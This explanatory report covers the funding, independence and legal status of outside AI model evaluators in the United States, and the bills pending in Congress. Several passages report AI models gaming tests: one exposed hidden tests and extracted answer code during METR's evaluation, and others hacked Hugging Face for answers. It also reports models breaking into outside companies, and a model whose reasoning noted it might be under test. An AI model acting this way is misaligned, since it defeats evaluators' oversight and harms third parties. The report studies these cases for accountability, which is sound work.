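# Independent AI Model Evaluation in the United States: Legal Status, Public Funding and the Risk to Research Independence

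## Who tests AI models today, and who pays

AI model evaluation is the testing of an AI model to measure what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. The companies that build the models do most of it themselves. A small group of outside organisations and a few government offices do the rest, usually with the developer's permission and often shortly before a release. In the United States, this arrangement rests mostly on voluntary agreements. Several bills in Congress would write outside testing into federal law and fund it publicly, but none had passed by early December 2026. Supporters argue that testers cannot be trusted while developers choose and pay them. Critics respond that government funding can also distort findings.

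### What an evaluation measures

A test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit METR (2026) illustrates the work. METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) keeps a collection of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Its staff run the model on the tasks, record which ones it completes, and calculate its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

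METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same software set-up. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests used to score its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes pushed the figure past 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

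A scoring decision changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20, and the conclusion about risk relied on figures from the company being tested. Anyone with leverage over the evaluator could apply pressure on the scoring or on the use of those figures. These problems are not unusual. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend are notoriously hard to build.

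METR was testing a capability. OpenAI distinguishes claims about capabilities from claims about safeguards (how well a model's protections withstand a given attack) and from comparisons of several models under equal conditions. All three are evaluations because each involves testing a model.

An audit covers more than a model's capabilities. An auditor checks whether a developer's practices and safety claims meet a stated standard, which can include the company's security, its controls on users and its internal governance. Most outside work so far has concentrated on what models can do, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for assessing whole organisations. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires something closer to a true audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models)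 must publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything, or to be providing meaningful oversight.

### The testers

Developers do most of the testing of their own models, and they usually test first. They publish some of their results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports the company's own pre-release tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the body that ran it. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The count includes only what companies chose to cite and relies on what evaluators and funders chose to disclose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes outside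 assessment as something to add "where appropriate" to confirm a company's claims, bring in independent methods and fill gaps in expertise.

Developers have good reasons to test their own models, since they have the models, the computers and most of the specialists. The objection is that they also decide what the public hears. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point to two disclosures from the summer of 2026. OpenAI reported that models under test had escaped a closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing at the time. Freedman and Hadfield, who support one of the bills in Congress, argue that the public knows of these incidents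 only because the companies volunteered them. This argument is more convincing for Anthropic's case than for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's security team had spotted suspicious activity itself.

Independent evaluators are separate from both the developers and the government. The few that exist tend to specialise: METR in what AI agents can do on their own, Apollo Research in deception and sabotage, and SecureBio in biological risk. University groups also build tests and study how outside testing should work. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

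Government evaluators are public offices that test models with their own staff. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, placed four models in simulations of an AI company's research team and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). The American counterpart is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which opened as the US AI Safety Institute and was known as CAISI until 2026. It tests models before release if their developers agree. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members exchange methods (*NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, 2026).

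Even government testers are not guaranteed access. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fixed a problem with the cybersecurity safeguards of its model GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute could not properly run the tests needed to verify the final version, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own statement.

### Four independent evaluators and their money

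Donations provide most of METR's funding. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employees has become stricter, as METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earlier wrote that the organisation was open to such gifts within limits. She also wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

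One of the incentives she named, free access to models, still exists. METR doesn't charge for its evaluations, but it uses large amounts of free tokens (the units of text companies use to meter model use) for evaluation, research and engineering. It also needs permission to access a model before its public release. Of the 15 model evaluation reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

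OpenAI gave METR access to the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's raw reasoning (the text it generates before it answers). In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before it was published. METR understood informally that the review was meant to check for confidential material, and reports that it changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information.

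METR got better terms for a broader exercise in early 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. None of the four could veto the public report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves, and each could withdraw unannounced at any time before approving the release of that information. METR takes no fee from developers, yet its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with them shaped the design of the exercise and some of the judgement calls in it. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

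Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. It asks its clients to pay a fair market price because it thinks evaluation should grow into an ordinary professional industry. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the safeguards: payment never depends on the result, Apollo accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a product team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, while philanthropy continued to pay for some of its research and policy work. Apollo reserves one board seat, and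 plans a second, for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. It is seeking customers for its tools among companies that develop AI agents, so a developer could end up buying both a test and a tool from Apollo, a situation the 2025 norms do not directly address.

AI developers that pay for testing do not necessarily give testers generous access. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. Access to the reasoning matters because it can show whether a model is responding to signs that it is being tested. When Apollo tested Google's model Argon, it found less misbehaviour than in earlier models, but Argon's reasoning mentioned far more often that it might be under test, and at one point included a greeting to the evaluators who would read it. This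 made Apollo less confident in the good result.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no payment from others, and it discloses which arrangement applied in every public report. It requests versions of a model without safety filters, to measure what the model could do if someone got round them, and it states publicly when access was too limited for a sound judgement. Developers see its reports in advance and may identify confidential business information, but they may not redact a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also sells licences for its tests to several frontier developers, and its *2025 in Review* describes these licences as a more durable basis for the work.

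Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), gets its money from donations and contracts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid and unpaid collaborations together, including model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI and the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, with OpenAI. Epoch aims to charge at least what an industry consultant would. Before it takes on a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything publishable. It also invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, as a hedge that would give it more money if AI advances quickly. These investments give Epoch as an institution a modest financial stake in the industry it evaluates, whereas Apollo bars individual staff with a financial interest in a developer from working on that developer's evaluation.

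### Where the money comes from

Developers support evaluators directly through fees, licence payments and free use of models, and indirectly through intermediaries. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropic partners set up in 2023 with more than $10 million, has paid for university work such as a University of Illinois project on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

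Philanthropy is the largest source of funding for METR and Epoch, and one foundation, Open Philanthropy (now named Coefficient Giving), has recommended grants to several evaluators. Its *Apollo Research General Support* describes a recommended grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo. The foundation also reports recommending $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general support. The grants on Epoch AI's list total about $48 million since 2022, nearly half of it in October 2026. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* similarly finds that a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds the field, and that this funding is concentrated well beyond what chance would produce. A change of priorities at one foundation could hurt several evaluators at once.

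Governments also pay for testing, though much of that money is European. Besides its support for METR, the British institute contracted Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. The European AI Office has hired METR and Epoch for technical advice, and SecureBio takes part in its contract for biological evaluations. SecureBio also won a research contract from the American centre in 2025. A larger federal programme would expand a kind of funding that already exists on a small scale.

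Good tests are expensive. A zero-day, a software flaw unknown to its maker, can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and an evaluator who wants new ones has to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

### Authorisation and appropriation

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. It first passes an authorisation, a law that creates the programme and permits spending on it but provides no money. It then passes an appropriation, a usually annual law that provides the money.

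If Congress authorised $20 million a year for five years in grants to independent evaluators, the responsible agency could draw up rules for the grants but could not award any until an appropriations act provided the money. That act might provide the full $20 million, $5 million or nothing. If funding fell from $20 million in the first year to $5 million in the second, an evaluator that had hired staff on the strength of the first grant might have to lay people off, even though the original act had not changed. Some federal laws both create a programme and fund it, but research grants rarely work that way. The authorisation can set lasting terms for an evaluator, such as a right to publish, but the work depends on funding that Congress decides each year. Legislators or officials who dislike a finding therefore have a regular opportunity to seek cuts.

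### The dispute over the paymaster

Evaluators paid by the developers they assess can face a conflict of interest long familiar in accounting. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. They see the same danger for AI evaluators, many of which are so small that one client matters a great deal. They add that an evaluator's staff may hold shares in a developer from an earlier job or hope to work for one later. Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropy too unpredictable to sustain the field, and propose that developers pay into a common fund that would choose the evaluators.

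Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on their clients by replacing the fees those clients pay. Critics object that evaluators would then depend on the government. An agency that awards grants can favour the questions it wants answered, attach conditions to publication, or decline to renew the grant of an evaluator whose results embarrass the administration or a company it regards as a national asset. Unless the law also granted access, evaluators would still need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, so a badly designed subsidy could leave them answerable to both the agency and the developer.

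## What it means for an evaluator to be independent

METR took no money from OpenAI to test GPT-5.6 Sol and scored the model by METR's own rules, but it needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Whether METR was independent in that test depends on which decision is meant, such as how to score the model or whether to publish the results. Calling an evaluator independent is therefore not very informative without specifying who it is independent of and in which decision.

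An evaluator is independent of a party in a given decision if it can decide without that party's approval, and without expecting to lose money, access or future work for deciding against the party's wishes. The second condition matters because a developer that never asks for a change can still influence an evaluator that knows which results would end the relationship. Research independence is this freedom in choosing questions and methods and in publishing results. Capture is the opposite extreme, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees or those who control its budget.

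Published definitions differ mainly on whom an evaluator must be independent of. Forum AI, a company that tests models for political bias, calls in *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* for assessors who are independent of the companies they evaluate and have no financial stake in the outcome. Firms like Forum AI could meet that standard even if they had ties to a government or a donor. Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments can add "methodological independence", a narrower term that covers how a test is conducted but not who chooses the tester or who releases the result.

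*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which also requires freedom from undue influence by whoever supplies the computers, data, money and model access that an evaluation needs. The researchers distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over these resources, and they applied the distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the resources were at most partially independent. The sample is small, but the researchers found a similar division of labour in international testing. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and no published record shows Kenya running a model.

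Adan and colleagues also treat independence as requiring the ability to run tests, repeat them and keep doing so over time. This stretches the meaning of independence, because an evaluator that can't afford computers lacks capacity but becomes dependent only if whoever supplies them has an interest in the result.

### Where each party can apply pressure

An evaluation involves at least six decisions: which question to ask, which method to use, what access to obtain, who does the work, how to interpret the results, and whether and when to publish them.

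Developers can influence all six. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it. Several of them work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from stronger rules, but their account fits the arrangements that METR and Apollo have disclosed. A company chooses the question when it invites a test of biological knowledge but not of its internal security. It shapes the method if it insists on its own benchmarks, or sees the test questions and trains the model on them. It also decides which versions of the model the evaluator can use and for how many days.

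Researchers who test a model without an invitation still depend on its developer, because they need user accounts, which Stanford HAI notes the company can restrict. A developer may also hire an evaluator's staff later, hold facts needed to interpret a result, and have a contractual right to redact or block the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that control over the evaluator's own notes and records is another source of influence. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing outside evaluators inside their companies with access like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already appeared.

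A government that pays for evaluations can favour some questions over others and require a particular standard test. It may get an evaluator access that a developer would otherwise refuse, then attach secrecy rules to what the evaluator learns. If the work needs security clearances, officials decide who may do it. They might also press for a lenient interpretation of results about a favoured company, or delay a report by classifying part of it. An agency's power to do these things to a grantee depends on the terms of the grant.

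Foundations mostly influence an evaluation before the work begins. One concerned about pandemics will pay for tests of biological knowledge and may have no interest in whether a chatbot misleads people about their benefits. The size of the grant limits how many people the evaluator can hire, and the foundation's staff may prefer methods they already know. A foundation usually has little say over access to models. It could influence interpretation in the opposite direction from a developer. If it gives because it thinks AI is dangerous, it may be more inclined to renew a grant after an alarming result than a dull one, and the evaluator may be slower to publish dull results.

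An evaluator's own views can affect the same decisions even without outside involvement. Someone convinced that models deceive people will look for deception, try harder to elicit it, hire colleagues who agree, and read an ambiguous transcript as evidence of it. A sceptic may stop looking too early. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology about a "monoculture", since many evaluators share social circles and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. They allow evaluators to have opinions but ask them not to let those opinions determine the findings in advance. Forensic science faced the same problem and had to develop safeguards, because expertise and good intentions did not prevent bias.

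Changing the source of funding would not reduce this kind of bias. Preregistration helps more, because the evaluator writes down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. Later exploration can still be useful, as long as the report labels it as such. Even so, Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, which disclosure and recusal can manage.

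### Independence, objectivity and quality

An evaluator can have independence, objectivity or quality without the other two. Independence describes the evaluator's position, while objectivity means that it follows the evidence even when the answer is unwelcome. Quality depends on whether the test measures what it should and whether the staff carried it out competently.

AI Lab Watch, a project that graded developers on their public safety practices, had no privileged access that Google could withdraw, but that also left it with little information about the company. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, recounts in his notes on third-party risk assessment that the project first rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. In Shlegeris's view, an evaluator that marks a company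 down for secrecy may misjudge its actual security, while one that makes its best guess gives companies with bad security a reason to stay quiet.

An evaluator can work outside a company without being independent of it. OpenAI, for instance, describes three kinds of collaboration with outside testers but calls only one of them "independent". Being outside the company also doesn't guarantee competent work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic found four incidents in which its models reached the open internet, and traced them all to evaluations built by a single outside partner. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The test environment had accidentally misled the models about their situation.

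Dependent evaluators can also do good work. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. METR relied on Anthropic for the non-public material it needed to check this argument, but its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the report as first received and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix explaining the differences. METR recommended that readers use the original version. The review shows that an evaluator can rely on a developer and still criticize its work, but not how often such reliance has softened other findings, because readers don't see what evaluators leave out.

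Tech Policy Press similarly argues that the American government's testing centre may run rigorous security tests, but that these tests are not independent of industry influence, because the centre works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

Independence matters most when outsiders can't check the work. If an evaluator publishes its test, data and reasoning, a reader who distrusts the funder can look for errors. Buck Shlegeris uses the term "evidence-laundering", not as an insult, for a report whose conclusion relies on unstated facts. Readers of such a report must trust the evaluator's judgement, so they have good reason to ask who could have influenced it.

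The quality of an evaluation needs to be checked separately from the evaluator's independence. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator may correctly apply a method that cannot support the claim. They want separate studies of whether methods work, and they want evaluators' skill tested with cases hidden among their ordinary ones. They would also let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not obtain a pass by withholding information.

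An evaluator's apparent independence can differ from its actual independence. If its pension fund owns a small share of every large technology company, it has a formal conflict of interest, but one that is unlikely to change its work. An unspoken understanding that a harsh report would end a partnership may change its work a great deal, and disclosure rules are less likely to reveal it because nothing is written down.

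### The frontier AI auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and more than forty co-authors, offers a detailed standard. It calls for third-party auditors who are free from commercial or political influence and whose conflicts of interest are carefully managed. A company's internal audit department does not qualify, however much autonomy it has. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, so they helped write a standard that could apply to their own employers.

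The paper's specific rules mostly concern developers' money and staff. A lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. The paper does not bar all shareholders because so many AI experts own shares in developers. An audit firm should avoid relying on one client for a material part of its revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but the paper suggests a higher limit may be necessary for frontier AI because there are so few possible clients. It also recommends that firms keep audits separate from consulting, and that staff observe a waiting period when they move between auditors and developers.

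The paper discusses political influence in much less detail. It proposes leaving most audits to private organisations under public oversight, partly because spreading authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. Spreading authority would limit what a single agency could do, but it would not protect a private auditor whose budget came from that agency.

The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusion. They measure the depth of the whole audit, and the independence rules are stricter at higher levels.

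| Level | Time and access | What the audit can catch | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions and some non-public information | Glaring problems; the auditor largely trusts the company's statements | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer; partial access to model internals, internal documents and staff | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice | Waiting periods, varied revenue, disclosed contract terms |
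| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment | Stricter financial disclosure; payment from a source other than the audited company |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Several separately selected teams; probably government involvement |

The paper loosely estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. As of January 2026, it described level 1 as the best existing practice and level 4 as infeasible. It predicts that level 4 will need a government for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. The most reliable audits would therefore involve a government, whose political influence the paper says should be kept out, so the lack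 of detailed rules on that influence is a real gap.

Like Apollo, the paper says that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but it considers this rule insufficient. An auditor with a guaranteed fee may still believe that its next contract or continued access depends on a favourable finding. The paper lists alternatives, including payment by insurers and funds run by regulators, but endorses none because the evidence is thin. It calls for progress towards a replacement by the end of 2026.

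### Four test cases

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator a fixed fee under a contract that lets the evaluator publish whatever it finds. The evaluator is then independent of the developer in what it publishes and, if the contract leaves the work to its judgement, in its methods and interpretation. But the developer chose the question by commissioning the test, and the right to publish doesn't stop it from hiring someone else next time. How much pressure this puts on the evaluator depends on how much of its income comes from the developer. An evaluator that gets 60% of its revenue from the developer might have to close if it lost the work, while one that gets 5% would only be inconvenienced.

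An evaluator funded by a federal grant has no such client to please. But if the agency can cancel the grant at will, the evaluator depends on the government in any decision that officials care about, even if no official ever complains. A useful test from Adan and colleagues is whether a provider can withdraw the resources at its own discretion. They classify philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, and credits from technology providers as only partly so. By that test, a grant that an agency can end at any moment is closer to the credits. A fixed three-year grant also exposes the evaluator to pressure at renewal, but an agency that can cancel at will could do so in the week before publication.

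A donor who owns shares in a developer has a conflict of interest, but needs some power over the evaluator to influence its findings. A donor has little such power after paying the whole grant in advance, with no seat on the board and no access to reports before the public, and more if the grant is renewed every year and the donor comments on drafts. It can also be hard to predict which way the donor would be biased, since a bad result for a rival might raise the value of the donor's shares. The equity rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* cover the people who carry out an audit, so a standard for evaluators would need to extend them to major funders. Disclosure would let readers judge the conflict, but only the terms of the grant could limit the donor's influence.

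The remaining evaluator takes no money from developers but needs their permission to test unreleased models. METR is close to this position. A commenter on Buck Shlegeris's notes compared it to having a sibling who confides in you on the condition that you never tell your parents, so that you lose either the access or your integrity. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning, but replied that Redwood mostly escapes it because losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. An evaluator's independence therefore depends on how much of its work would stop if a developer shut it out. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a developer is less likely to restrict access halfway through a review, or block questions about a worrying result, if the two sides agree on written access rights beforehand.

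An unpaid evaluator that must request access to each new model may be less independent of the developer than a paid one with fees and access guaranteed for three years. Legal tests based only on money would not account for this. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary, Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. The unpaid evaluator would meet the financial condition even if its access were precarious. The bills in Congress set their own tests.

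## What the bills in Congress would do

The federal bills on AI evaluation follow two approaches. In one, Congress establishes a public office by law to test AI models with its own staff. In the other, the government licenses private auditors, and developers must hire one. The choice affects who can put pressure on the evaluator. The head of a public office depends on the officials who appointed them and the legislators who vote on the budget, while a licensed auditor depends on the developers who hire it and the government that licenses it.

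The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), a 2026 House bill written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, uses the public-office model. It would write the existing federal testing office, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), into law. The bill would name the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and place it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

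The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, combines the two models. It would write the testing office into law and authorise it to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that audit frontier developers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which the pair introduced in July, would keep the IVOs but have a new under secretary at the Commerce Department license them. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

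### Where the bills stand

None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. This section describes H.R. 9363 using the text dated 16 June, before the committee's vote.

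The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Its IVO provisions reappeared, with changes, in the FRONTIER Act. Three Republican and three Democratic sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, and it was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was pushing for a September markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

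Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the new version alongside Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

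All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, which is a change for the FRONTIER Act. Its June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text would have stopped states from imposing new auditing duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's audit law, SB 315, among its targets.

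The Senate has its own bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952), which would put the testing office into law. The Commerce Secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of American and competitors' systems. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the bill as a longstanding bipartisan measure. The June draft borrows text from the bill.

The three House texts compare as follows.

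| | AI Security and Innovation Act (June text) | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or audits | Government staff | Government staff test; private IVOs audit | Private IVOs and compliance auditors |
| Who appoints the head | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No amount; a fee covers registration only |
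| Duration | Five years | Three years for the office | No end date |
| Access | Voluntary | Mandatory for IVOs, voluntary for the office | Mandatory for IVOs and compliance auditors |
| Who picks and pays the evaluator | The office does the work itself | The developer | The developer |
| Publication | At the director's discretion | Summaries of combined findings | Redacted report within 30 days |
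| Confidentiality | Company information stays private without consent | The same, for information given to the office | Developer may redact on listed grounds |
| Independence test | None | Independence from the AI industry | Independence from the AI industry |

### Who runs the office, and for how long

None of the House texts requires the Senate to confirm the head of the office, sets a fixed term, or limits the reasons for dismissal. A Secretary who disliked a finding could replace the official responsible for it without violating any of these bills.

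H.R. 9363 and the June draft both guarantee the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A director could use these channels to get a warning past a reluctant Secretary, but only to other parts of the same administration.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions. The new under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and which changes to a model or framework count as significant. The Secretary would consult the under secretary before suspending a model but would not need the under secretary's agreement.

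Under its sunset clause, H.R. 9363 would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, but the bill authorises money for six fiscal years. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, the office would lose its legal basis on 1 January 2032, three months into the last of those fiscal years. Congress could fix this by renewing the law, but renewal would also give anyone unhappy with the office a chance to change its terms.

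The main parts of the June draft, the testing office and the transparency rules for developers, would expire after three years. Developers would have a year to hire their first IVO, which leaves about two years of audits, or four or five rounds at two a year, before the office that licenses IVOs expires. A new audit firm would have to recruit scarce specialists and obtain a licence for a market that might close soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act has no sunset clause, which makes it a better basis for a lasting auditing profession.

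### The budgets

H.R. 9363 would authorise $120 million over six fiscal years and let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual federal pay rules. The June draft would authorise $300 million over three years and remove the 15-person limit on those hires. Its office would also have much more to do, including licensing IVOs, reading their reports and handling safety incident reports. These sums are authorisations, so Congress would still decide each year how much of the money to provide.

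The June draft would let the director charge fees to IVOs and large frontier developers, up to the cost of the office's work, and spend the money without a further appropriation. This would protect part of the office's budget from annual votes, but it would also make the office partly reliant on the companies it oversees.

The FRONTIER Act does not specify a funding amount. Its only fee covers the cost of registering large developers. Congress could appropriate money for the under secretary, but the bill provides no dedicated funding source for licensing auditors or reviewing their reports.

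A shortage of money could delay the bill's main requirement, because a developer has no duty to hire an IVO until a year after the under secretary first licenses one with room to take the work. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but none for the first licence. An administration that opposed the audits could put them off indefinitely by licensing nobody, and an underfunded office could cause the same delay unintentionally. Under the June draft, the duty would have begun a year after enactment even if no IVO had been licensed, so developers might have faced a requirement they could not meet.

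### Access and confidentiality

H.R. 9363 would keep access to developers' models voluntary. The director would set up a process for agreements that let the office run classified and unclassified evaluations of risks to national or economic security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The bill gives the director no power to make or enforce rules, so a developer that disliked one set of results could decline the next test.

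The bill would let the office sign these agreements with any organisation that has demonstrated an ability to "develop or evaluate" a frontier system, so evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research might qualify. However, an agreement with the office would not require a developer to give the evaluator any access.

Information that a company gives the office would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Even if the information showed a serious flaw, the office could not publish it without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the related activity. These terms should make companies more willing to share sensitive material. The text is unclear about how far the protection extends to the office's own test results when those rely on company information.

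The June draft has nearly the same terms for information given to the office, but it gives IVOs a legal right of access. A large frontier developer would have to provide, in good time, unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could impose security protocols, "access limitations" and confidentiality requirements, but only if it tailored them narrowly to protect trade secrets and business information. The July text drops "access limitations" from that list, which slightly favours the auditor.

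Both texts would require an IVO to describe in its report any material limit on its access. Apollo Research had brief access to GPT-6 Astra. A licensed IVO in the same position could demand more time if the work reasonably needed it, and would have to report a refusal that affected its conclusions.

The FRONTIER Act would also require a separate annual audit of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor would need no licence and would have a similar right of access, but the developer could forbid it to take notes, copy documents or remove material from the premises. Without notes, an auditor would struggle to defend a disputed finding months later. IVOs, by contrast, would have to keep the unredacted report and its supporting materials for at least five years.

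### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both the June draft and the July text, the developer would "retain" the IVO, which means choosing and paying it. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office prefers private auditors to a federal regulator because it considers them "inherently more agile" (*Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). Both versions would keep the commercial relationship that worries supporters of outside evaluation, and would add a licensing agency to oversee it.

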